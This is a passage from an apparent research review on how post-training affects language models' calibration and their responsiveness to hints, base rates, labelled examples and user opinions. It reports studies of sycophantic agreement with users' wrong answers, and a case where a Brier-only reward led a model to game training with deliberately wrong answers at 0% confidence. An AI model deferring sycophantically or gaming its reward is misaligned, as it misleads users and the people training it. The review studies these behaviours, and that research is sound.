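To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to its activations. A belief's stability is the fraction of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which this probability stays above the threshold. Post-trained models typically had a stability of 0.88 on the locations of cities. Stability was lower for the uses of medicines (0.71) and the definitions of words (0.74).

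Dies and colleagues compared twelve base models with their post-trained versions in these three subjects, using only beliefs that both versions held. The post-trained version had higher average stability in 28 of the 36 comparisons. Dies and colleagues call this a tendency rather than a uniform effect, because the difference varied widely in size and some comparisons went the other way. The 36 comparisons also aren't independent, since each pair of models appears three times.

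Most of the added statements are irrelevant to the belief. The location of Surat doesn't affect whether Oslo is in Norway, so a model's confidence about Oslo shouldn't change when a prompt mentions Surat. Higher stability is desirable in such cases, but Dies and colleagues point out that it isn't always, because a wrong belief that withstands all counterevidence is also highly stable.

The threshold complicates the comparison between base and post-trained models. Dies and colleagues set it separately for each model and subject, at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. If a belief's probability falls to 0.45 when the model reads another statement, it still counts as a belief under a threshold of 0.40 but not under one of 0.50. A post-trained model could therefore have a higher stability score just because its threshold is lower.

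They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, then having a simulated user challenge each one three times. In post-trained models, the less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 cases, although the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 11 of them. The effect was closer to zero in base models, but these models had to read the conversation as a plain transcript, which may have weakened it.

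The Llama-3.2-3B results don't match EoBench. On city locations, the base version's beliefs were substantially more stable than the Instruct version's, but in EoBench the base version gave way to false claims more often. The Instruct version on city locations was also the only one of 36 cases with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero, meaning that its more stable beliefs moved more under challenge. Stability seems to be a poor guide to how this model responds to a user.

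### Stated base rates

For base rates, the direction is mostly reversed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. In one experiment, he told the models in the prompt that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI.

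Laubrock measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), which he treats as the model's log-odds that an AI wrote the text. An ideal observer adds the log-odds of the base rate to the evidence from the text. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should therefore shift the log-odds for every text by the same amount:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

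The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the ideal. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, a version of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 trained for explicit reasoning, shifted by 1.21, compared with 1.17 for its base model.

These differences are large in terms of probability. The table shows what each shift would mean for a text that the model would otherwise rate as equally likely to come from a human or an AI, assuming the shift is symmetric.

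| Observer | Shift in log-odds | Probability of "AI" at a stated 20% | Probability of "AI" at a stated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.77 | 20% | 80% |
| Base model, smallest shift | 0.18 | 48% | 52% |
| Base model, largest shift | 1.40 | 33% | 67% |
| OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 35% | 65% |
| Other post-trained models, smallest shift | 3.67 | 14% | 86% |
| Other post-trained models, largest shift | 10.93 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

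In the post-trained models, the shift also varied considerably between texts, while in the base models it was nearly the same for every text, as it should be. The shift depended on wording too. The original sentence named the share of AI texts first. When Laubrock named the human share first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2, both still well above the ideal. He tested this second wording in only three model families.

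Laubrock treats the ideal shift as a reference point, not a rule, because a sensible judge might discount a stated base rate if conditions are changing. The stated shares also weren't tied to the real shares of AI text, which were about 80% for chat messages, 63% for newspaper segments and half for textbook summaries. As with Kumaran and colleagues' fictional adviser, the results therefore can't show whether the stated shares improved the models' judgments.

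#### The scale of the log-odds

Laubrock's main caveat is that post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 in base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in post-trained models. Divided by this standard deviation, the shifts are 0.9 to 3.3 for base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for post-trained models, which removes much of the difference. The relative shift still rose after post-training in five of the six families, but with the second wording it rose only in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.8 to 4.2. In OLMo 2 it hardly changed (2.5 and 2.4).

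This is what we would expect if post-training sharpened the models' probabilities. Suppose the earlier regression describes a base model with slopes $\beta_{\text{prior}}$ and $\beta_{\text{signal}}$ and no intercept, where the signal is the log-odds $b$ of the stated base rate. If post-training only multiplies all the model's log-odds by a factor $k$, its new probabilities without and with the base-rate sentence, $q$ and $q'$, satisfy

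$$\operatorname{logit}(q') = \beta_{\text{prior}}\operatorname{logit}(q) + k\,\beta_{\text{signal}}\,b$$

The measured weight on the signal grows by the factor $k$, even though the model balances the signal against its own evidence as before. A temperature of 2.5 repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model in 2022. If $k$ is also 2.5, a shift of 1.40 becomes 3.5, which is close to the smallest of the five large shifts.

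Sharpening therefore tends to worsen calibration, by making token probabilities overconfident, while increasing measured responsiveness to a signal. This is the reverse of the pattern that Cataneo describes. Laubrock's main analysis doesn't include a calibration measure, but other results in the paper suggest overconfidence. The post-trained models' log-odds became more extreme while their ability to distinguish AI texts from human ones fell on average, so it would be surprising if their calibration had improved.

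Sharpening explains the EoBench results less easily, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number never changes which of two answers is more probable. If the EoBench models gave their most probable answer, sharpening alone would have left their context-following rates unchanged. The rates fell for most pairs, so the false statements must have lost influence relative to what the models remembered.

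Laubrock compared only base and final models in the main analysis of base rates, so the results don't show which stage of training caused the change. But he tracked the ability to recognize AI texts across training stages, and most of the change in that ability occurred during SFT.

### Labelled examples

Laubrock also tested labelled examples as a signal. Before each text, the prompt showed 2, 8 or 16 other labelled texts, half written by humans and half by AI. Unlike the stated base rate, these labels were always correct, so a model that used them well should have improved at the task.

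He measured performance with $d'$, a signal detection statistic for how well a model's log-odds separate human texts from AI texts. A value of 0 is chance performance, and 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. A negative value means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

Two examples hardly raised $d'$, but 16 raised it reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, counting base and post-trained models together. The gain differed reliably between a base model and its post-trained version in only two of five comparisons. OLMo 2 gained 0.54 more on chat messages as a base model, and Qwen3 gained 0.31 more on textbook summaries after post-training.

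Post-training didn't consistently make the models learn less from examples, but the post-trained models still did worse than the base models in all five cases with 16 examples in the prompt. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, had a $d'$ of 0.48 on chat messages as a base model and −0.27 after post-training. Comparing only final performance would have suggested that the post-trained models ignored the examples.

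### User opinions

The usual concern is that a post-trained model will be too responsive to a user's stated opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, credit Sharma and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing several forms of sycophancy. For example, a model may adopt an opinion the user states, or back down when the user merely asks "Are you sure?".

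Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering that the models could reliably answer correctly. They then added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8% of the questions. When the user questioned the model's answer without proposing another, the model changed its answer on 38.6%. Two other post-trained models changed their answers much less often when questioned this way (10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B), so post-training doesn't inevitably produce high sycophancy.

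To find out how the opinion affects the answer, they looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the prompt. They ran each question with and without the opinion. Then, in the run with the opinion, they replaced a single head's output with its output from the run without the opinion, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer. An effect of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference.

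They found two groups of attention heads. One group, in earlier layers, carries the user's opinion to the position where the model will answer. The other, in later layers, retrieves the answer itself, whether or not the user gives an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the outputs of four heads in the first group cut the rate of agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%, on questions selected because the opinion had changed the model's answer.

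The researchers repeated this analysis on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. They changed the opinion to a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because a base model hasn't learned who "I" refers to in a conversation, and retested the Instruct model with the same wording. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, so post-training didn't create the mechanism. But the Instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and only 0.051 in the base model. The strongest answer-retrieval heads had nearly identical effects in the two models, at 0.118 and 0.117.

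Selecting the heads that were strongest in the Instruct model favours that model somewhat. This doesn't account for the whole difference, because a line fitted to all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which also indicates larger effects after post-training.

This result can be consistent with EoBench, where the same Llama-3.1-8B pair followed false statements much less after post-training, because the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues measured each head's effect as a fraction of the model's total shift, and they compared the models on questions where both had followed the false statement. Their result describes how the statement changes the answer when it does, and they don't report how often the base model followed it. Post-training could make these heads more important when the model follows a false statement, while making it do so less often.

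The result is weak evidence for Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF makes models too deferential, because it comes from a single pair of models and doesn't isolate preference training. Stronger opinion heads make a model worse when the user is wrong, as the user was in all of these tests, but they might also help it accept a valid correction.

### The direction of change by signal

Post-training can make a model less responsive to one signal in its prompt and more responsive to another, so it can't be changing a single, general responsiveness. Post-trained Gemma 3 12B accepted far fewer false assertions than its base model in EoBench, but it was also one of the five post-trained models that overreacted to a base rate in Laubrock's experiment. Qwen3-8B became more responsive to both false assertions and the base rate after post-training.

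None of the comparisons reviewed here measured both how well calibrated the models' own answers were and how responsive the models were to signals. Testing for a trade-off requires both measurements. Cataneo's experiment attempted to make both, and the table includes it for reference.

| Signal | Source | Responsiveness after post-training | Is the change an improvement? | Calibration on the same models? |
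|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assertion | Du and colleagues | Lower for most pairs, higher for Qwen3-8B | Mostly yes, but the study has no true assertions | No |
| Other statements the model doesn't reject | Dies and colleagues | Lower in 28 of 36 comparisons, judging by internal states | Probably, if the statements are irrelevant | Not for the models' own answers |
| Stated base rate | Laubrock | Higher in five of six families | No clear improvement, since too small a shift became too large | Not in the main analysis |
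| Correctly labelled examples | Laubrock | No consistent change | No consistent change | Not in the main analysis |
| Wrong answer stated in the prompt | Chen and colleagues | Opinion heads have larger effects, but the change in how often the model yields is unknown | Unclear, and harmful if it makes the model yield more often | No |
| Checker's confidence figure, with a casual question | Cataneo | Reported as lower, but without a clear base-model result | Unclear, since the figures apparently carried no information | Yes, but with an unspecified confidence measure |

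## Competing explanations for an unresponsive model

Suppose a better experiment showed that the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B ignores a checker's figure in conversation and the base version doesn't. Preference training could be the cause, but at least seven other explanations would fit some of the evidence. Several of them imply that post-training removed nothing useful from the model.

### Rewards for sounding sure

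Cataneo attributes the unresponsiveness to an "assertiveness prior", a tendency to sound helpful and confident that dominates when a user asks a casual question. The strongest argument for this account is that human judges and reward models favour assured answers, so a model gets more reward for stating high confidence regardless of what else the conversation contains.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this could weaken the effect of a hint. Suppose the starting model outputs only two confidence levels, 25% and 95%. It outputs 95% nine times out of ten without a hint and two times out of ten after a low hint, so its average confidence is 88% without the hint and 39% with it. Suppose also that 95% earns one more point of reward than 25% in every context, and that $\beta = 0.25$. The optimum multiplies the odds of outputting 95% by $e^4 \approx 55$ in both cases. The averages become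 95% and 90%, so the effect of the hint shrinks from 49 percentage points to 5.

This explanation works only if the reward for confidence is the same in every context. A judge who can see the checker's warning might prefer a lower confidence score, and training on that preference would make the model respond more strongly to it. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested all gave higher rewards to high confidence scores, but the tests didn't include warnings.

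*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) offers some evidence that the preference stage matters. RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite. A reward model scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. Human raters also penalized doubt without favouring certainty. Preference training therefore seems to discourage hedging more than it encourages maximum confidence.

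*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a mechanism that could produce the habit. In instruction-tuned models, a small group of components raises stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and adjusting just ten of them improved calibration considerably. This default might also outweigh a checker's figure. But the paper leaves the comparison of pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints to future work, so it doesn't show which stage creates or strengthens the mechanism.

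If preference training is the cause, the loss of responsiveness should grow with the number of preference-training steps and be largest in conversational prompts. Cataneo's results fit the prediction about conversational prompts, but nobody seems to have tested the one about training steps by measuring responsiveness at successive checkpoints. The closest evidence is from *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which measured wrong answers given with high token probability. SFT raised their share from 0.28% to 1.16% in the Tülu 3 models, and DPO and RLVR increased their number further, by a factor of up to 13.7 across Mistral and Llama models. RLVR doesn't use judges' opinions, so this looks more like a general effect of maximizing reward than a result of judges liking an assured tone.

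The Instruct model's average response of 65% also fits poorly with the idea that it learned to sound sure in every context, since such a model should report something closer to 95%.

### A question that doesn't mention the checker

The Instruct model may have ignored the hint because "How confident are you?" asks for its own confidence. A person asked this might also leave out a colleague's opinion. If this explanation is right, the base model should ignore the hint under the same question, provided it gives a usable answer. Mentioning the checker in the prompt should also make the Instruct model respond to the hint without retraining. The results fit this second prediction, since the Instruct model's answers were closer to the hint under all three prompts that referred to it.

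*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows that instructions can change how much a post-trained model relies on outside information. The researchers put a correct or incorrect claim before a multiple-choice question and attributed it to the user or to a document. With a neutral system prompt, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode kept a correct answer despite a wrong claim in 45% of cases. This rose to 57% with a system prompt instructing the model to rely only on its own knowledge, and fell to 33% with one instructing it to rely on the user.

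But models also use outside information when nobody asks them to. The neutral prompt requested only the letter of an answer. On questions they would otherwise have gotten wrong, the 27 models accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and source. They kept a correct answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time on average. A missing instruction therefore can't explain unresponsiveness in general. It might still explain Cataneo's result, because asking a model how confident it is differs from asking it which answer is right.

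### A hint that carried no information

Cataneo's hints apparently had no connection to whether the answers were right, so ignoring them was the best policy. For example, after a 25% hint, reporting 65% gives a better Brier score than copying the hint whenever the model solves more than 45% of the problems. If it solved 77.7%, which is Meta's figure under a different prompt, the scores would be 0.19 for reporting 65% and 0.45 for copying (lower is better).

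The hints were worthless, but that doesn't explain why the model ignored them. As far as the published procedure shows, the model wasn't given the checker's past record, so it had little basis for recognizing that the hints were worthless. If models were good at recognizing worthless advice, they would at least ignore advice that the prompt describes as worthless.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested this on a Gemma and a Qwen model with four-option exam questions from MMLU. The prompt gave a predictor's pick and accuracy. The earlier formula for advice on questions with several options gives the pick a strength of zero when the predictor is right 25% of the time, −1.8 at 5% and −3.5 at 1%. At 0%, the model should rule the option out. Instead, both models moved substantially towards the predicted option at both 25% and 0%. They also moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%, although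 1% is stronger evidence against it.

These models didn't ignore uninformative advice, so it would be surprising if Llama-3.2-3B ignored the hints because it had correctly judged them uninformative. The hints' lack of information still matters when interpreting Cataneo's result, because an ideal observer who knew where the hints came from would also have a correlation near zero.

### Copying by the base model

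The base model's near-perfect correlations might only show that it repeats numbers from the prompt. When the task is to report the hint, a model that copies the number gives the same response as one that understands the task.

Responses to the prompt for the lower of two values can distinguish between the two explanations. The base model's average answer of 90% suggests that it didn't parse the request and may have repeated the wrong number. If so, the base model should also repeat numbers unrelated to its confidence, and post-training should weaken this tendency.

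Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found that base models reuse earlier text more automatically than instruct models. They asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving, showing each word four times in the same context. By the fourth time, the log-probability of the right category relative to the wrong one had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in the base models. It rose less in most instruct models and fell in two.

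When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the context with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain, so most of the gain depended on seeing those answers, which is close to copying. Disabling the attention heads that look up earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the gain only in base models. Sharpened probabilities can't explain the weaker effect in instruct models, because sharpening would have made their gains larger.

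The results are different for irrelevant numbers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested these by putting a sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or a high number, before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers. The table shows how far each number moved the model's expected answer, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest options.

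| Model | Low number, base | Low number, instruct | High number, base | High number, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | −0.141 | +0.134 | +0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | −0.063 | +0.042 | +0.023 |

Three of the four effects were larger after instruction tuning. Post-training may therefore weaken a model's tendency to repeat earlier text without making it less sensitive to numbers in the prompt. Copying remains a good explanation for the behavior of Cataneo's base model, because it fits all three reported prompts, including the one where the model failed.

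### Supervised fine-tuning or distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might reduce responsiveness before preference training starts. Few SFT examples probably show an assistant lowering its confidence after a checker's warning. If SFT is the cause, most of the drop in responsiveness should already be present at the SFT checkpoint.

Laubrock measured how well models' answers distinguished AI texts from human ones at successive stages of training. Most of the change in $d'$ came with SFT:

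| Model | Texts | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 | Newspaper segments | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 2 | Chat messages | −0.07 | +0.38 | +0.28 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Textbook summaries | +0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Chat messages | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 3 Think | Newspaper segments | +0.60 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

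There were exceptions. OLMo 3 Instruct's score on chat messages fell mainly at the preference stage, from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO, and Apertus showed no clear change at any stage on newspaper segments. SFT also improved OLMo 2's answers on chat messages.

Laubrock also swapped internal states between the base and SFT versions of Apertus, halfway through the network, while they judged textbook summaries. Giving the SFT model the base model's states for the text left $d'$ near zero, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question and the answer cue that followed raised $d'$ to +0.41, about the base model's level. At that depth, SFT seems to have changed how the model uses the text to answer the question more than how it represents the text. A change like this could make a hint affect the model's answer to one question but not to another.

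In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. A small share of the fine-tuning data can therefore change how a model makes a judgment, even on kinds of text the examples didn't cover.

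These results all concern judgments about a text, and recognizing AI writing is a different skill from updating on a checker's verdict. Li, Chu and colleagues give more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on questions without outside claims. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 64%, and it kept correct answers against wrong claims more often (38% of cases, up from 25%). But it also accepted correct claims less often when its own answer was wrong (79%, down from 86%). Qwen3-8B changed in the same directions. Some of the drop in acceptance may occur because the questions a model still gets wrong after training are probably harder than those it got wrong before.

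*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* suggests that ordinary examples could have this effect because a model that already learned an answer in pretraining can reproduce it without reading the context. Such an example teaches the model nothing about using context. The same dataset can therefore affect models differently, depending on what each learned in pretraining.

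SFT can also raise confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that it increased the average token probability of most outputs, whether or not their quality improved. But the effect of a training method depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), SFT kept confidence useful while a model was still reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning made it most useful for judging finished solutions.

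Distillation makes it even harder to attribute the change to one training stage. Some of Llama 3's SFT examples came from preference-trained models, so finding the change at the SFT checkpoint would show when it happened but wouldn't fully rule out preference training as its original source.

### A stronger prior

Under Bayes' rule, the same outside verdict should move a very confident model by fewer percentage points than a less confident one. If post-training makes a model more accurate and its confidence rises to match, a smaller change in confidence is correct. In that case, the gap in responsiveness between the base and post-trained models should mostly disappear when researchers measure changes in log-odds.

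The strength of a prior depends on the model's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that irrelevant numbers had less influence on more confident models, whether or not those models were accurate. Models may be confident partly because they recognize an answer as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that when the model's answer was presented as the user's, calibration improved by up to 26% and the gap between base and instruction-tuned models narrowed.

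High certainty doesn't always keep a model from changing its answer, though. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single piece of contrary context in 97% to 100% of cases when their certainty was low and in 94% to 99% when it was high. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

Li, Chu and colleagues' regression allows a better test because it controls for whether the model would have answered correctly by itself. The table shows how much a correct claim multiplied the odds of a right answer before and after post-training. If post-training only strengthened the prior, these figures should stay roughly the same.

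| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without a claim | Effect of a correct user claim | Effect of a correct document claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 32% → 32% | 59.8 → 12.1 | 49.9 → 18.5 |
| Llama3-70B | GSM8K | 45% → 60% | 42.6 → 4.1 | 53.3 → 6.0 |
| Llama3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 60% → 76% | 10.0 → 12.5 | 7.8 → 11.4 |
| Llama3-70B | CommonsenseQA | 74% → 82% | 12.9 → 7.0 | 10.6 → 8.1 |
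| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | GSM8K | 54% → 50% | 9.4 → 15.6 | 12.3 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | CommonsenseQA | 82% → 82% | 10.1 → 15.9 | 10.5 → 17.1 |

For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the effect of a correct user claim fell to about a fifth of its earlier value, although accuracy didn't change. A stronger prior can't explain the drop, because the weight on the model's own answer barely changed, with an odds ratio of 8.2 in both versions. On CommonsenseQA, the same model became more accurate and slightly more responsive.

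The Llama3-8B result on GSM8K is probably the best published evidence that post-training can reduce a useful kind of responsiveness, because the claims were correct. The Qwen3 results show that this doesn't happen in every model family. The models had to choose from four options without working the problem out, so the 32% accuracy doesn't reflect how well they solve such problems when they can reason.

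### Stated confidence in round numbers

A model's stated confidence can stay the same when its underlying estimate changes. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) collected confidence ratings from six models on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the two Llama 4 models most often gave 90. If a model's estimate falls from 93% to 88% and it rounds both to 90%, its answer doesn't change. If this rounding explains the unresponsiveness, token probabilities should respond to a checker more smoothly than stated confidence does.

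*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and also 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. The worst cases were questions where the token probabilities showed real uncertainty but the model still stated high confidence.

Replies without a usable number are another problem. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a usable confidence in fewer than 5% of cases on three of five datasets. If many of the Instruct model's replies to Cataneo's casual question also lacked a usable number, the average of 65% covers only the replies that had one.

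The replies could still cluster at 90% or 95% even though they average 65%. If the model answered 95% in 57% of conversations and copied a 25% hint in the rest, the average would also be 65%. The model would then have followed the hint in more than 40% of conversations. The correlation of 0.036 counts against this, because that much copying should produce a visible correlation unless nearly all the hints were the same. A histogram of the replies would show whether they cluster this way.

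Rounding is a limited explanation. It can hide a small change, but a strong signal should move a model from one round number to a much lower one. Most of the published evidence on clustering also comes from post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether base models cluster less.

### Distrust of unsupported claims

Post-training may teach models to discount claims that come without a source or an argument, such as a bare "25%" from an unfamiliar checker. If so, the same figure should have more effect when it comes with a reason, a track record or a trusted source.

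*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found this kind of scepticism in all three model families it tested. When the prompt contained a short false statement that contradicted a fact the model had learned, the instruct version followed it much less often than the base version. The extra scepticism was specific to short, unsupported contradictions. Instruct models also more often gave neither the true nor the false answer, and for Gemma such responses rose from 0 to 48. These findings fit the earlier EoBench result, in which most post-trained models resisted false claims more than their base versions did.

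A model's responsiveness also depends on the source of the signal. In Li, Chu and colleagues' experiments, post-training reduced the influence of user claims relative to document claims from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. When the researchers built each claim into a sentence about the question, instead of writing only "The answer is 18", the two sources had almost equal influence across all 27 models.

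Two results limit this explanation. The models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* followed a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong, so they discounted unreliable signals inconsistently at best. The base rates in Laubrock's prompts were also short and unsupported, yet five of six post-trained models overreacted to them. Perhaps post-trained models discount a short claim mainly when it contradicts what they have learned or already written. A base rate doesn't contradict a learned fact, but a low hint contradicts the solution the model has just written.

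### Which explanations leave a trade-off

The trade-off is real only if the training that improves a model's calibration also makes it worse at updating appropriately. Some of these explanations would mean that there is no trade-off, while others would mean only that it has a different cause.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the trade-off |
|---|---|
| Preference training rewards assurance | It could be real, if the same training improves calibration |
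| The question didn't ask about the hint | Removed, since the model can use the hint when asked |
| The hint was uninformative | Removed for this experiment, since ignoring the hint did no harm |
| The base model copies numbers | Removed, since the base model wasn't updating appropriately |
| SFT or distillation caused the change | Still possible, with a different cause |
| The post-trained model has a stronger prior | Removed, since a smaller change is correct |
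| Stated confidence clusters at round numbers | Removed from the model's underlying estimate, but users would still see an unresponsive number |
| Post-training teaches distrust of unsupported claims | Still possible if the model also discounts reliable checkers, otherwise removed |

Many of these explanations can be true at once. The base model might copy numbers too readily while the Instruct model gives them too little weight, and both would widen the gap between the two models. A model that reads the casual question as a request for its own opinion might also answer with a habitual round number. SFT and preference training could each cause part of the change. Every other explanation could also hold if the hint carried no information, because that affects whether ignoring the hint was a mistake, not why the model ignored it.

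The stronger prior is harder to combine with distrust of the signal. If the prior explains the whole gap, both models give the signal the same weight in log-odds, whereas distrust means that the post-trained model gives it less. Each could explain part of the gap, but they can't both explain all of it.

Copying by the base model and the wording of the question seem the most likely explanations for Cataneo's results, and neither involves a trade-off between calibration and responsiveness. If such a trade-off exists elsewhere, SFT is at least as plausible a cause as preference training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, SFT improved calibration far more than DPO or GRPO did, and in Li, Chu and colleagues' experiments, SFT without outside claims made models less willing to accept correct ones. The two sets of experiments used different models and training data, and nobody has yet shown both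 effects in the same model.

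## Training a model to be calibrated and to update

A training run that improved both calibration and responsiveness would show that the two don't inherently conflict. Ordinary preference training could still create a conflict between them, because its reward doesn't measure whether the model's confidence is accurate or whether the model changed it by the right amount.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the use of signals

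A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is lowest at $q = p$.

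When the prompt contains an outside signal, $p$ is the probability that the answer is right given that signal. A model that ignores the signal gets an extra penalty equal to the variance of the probabilities it should have reported. In the earlier example of the 80% reliable checker, the correct reports were 86% and 27%. Their variance is 0.084, which is the gap between the Brier scores of the model that ignores the checker and the model that updates correctly.

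The same reward discourages responding to uninformative signals. If a hint carries no information, $p$ is the same whatever the hint, and moving towards it only adds to the penalty. Training on apparently uninformative hints like Cataneo's would teach a model to ignore them. The reward also only teaches a model how to respond to the signals that appear in training, at the reliability they have there. A model trained with a checker that is right 95% of the time might rely too much on a less accurate one.

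### Adding calibration to a correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward of this kind, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

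In RLCR, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while a wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%. RLCR checks whether the answer is correct, whereas the corrections by Leng and colleagues use a reward model to judge quality.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues applied such a reward to whole responses, the model did this, and its accuracy fell to zero. With both terms, a model that honestly reports $q = p$ earns an expected reward of

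$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier term, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero. In a toy task with five possible outcomes, the model trained with the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, while the Brier version reached 34% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't fail this way, but it did slightly worse than the Brier version.

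In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They compared RLCR with RLVR, which rewards only correctness, and tested both methods on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
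|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR's lower ECE on HotpotQA comes from higher accuracy, as is familiar. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so the model must have reported near-certain confidence for almost every answer. RLCR improved calibration itself, because accuracy was about the same as with RLVR and confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On other datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still high, but it is about half the base model's. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 after RLCR and 0.26 after RLVR at almost equal accuracy.

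The reward improved calibration more than the request to analyse uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. RLCR also worked on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model. Its ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR.

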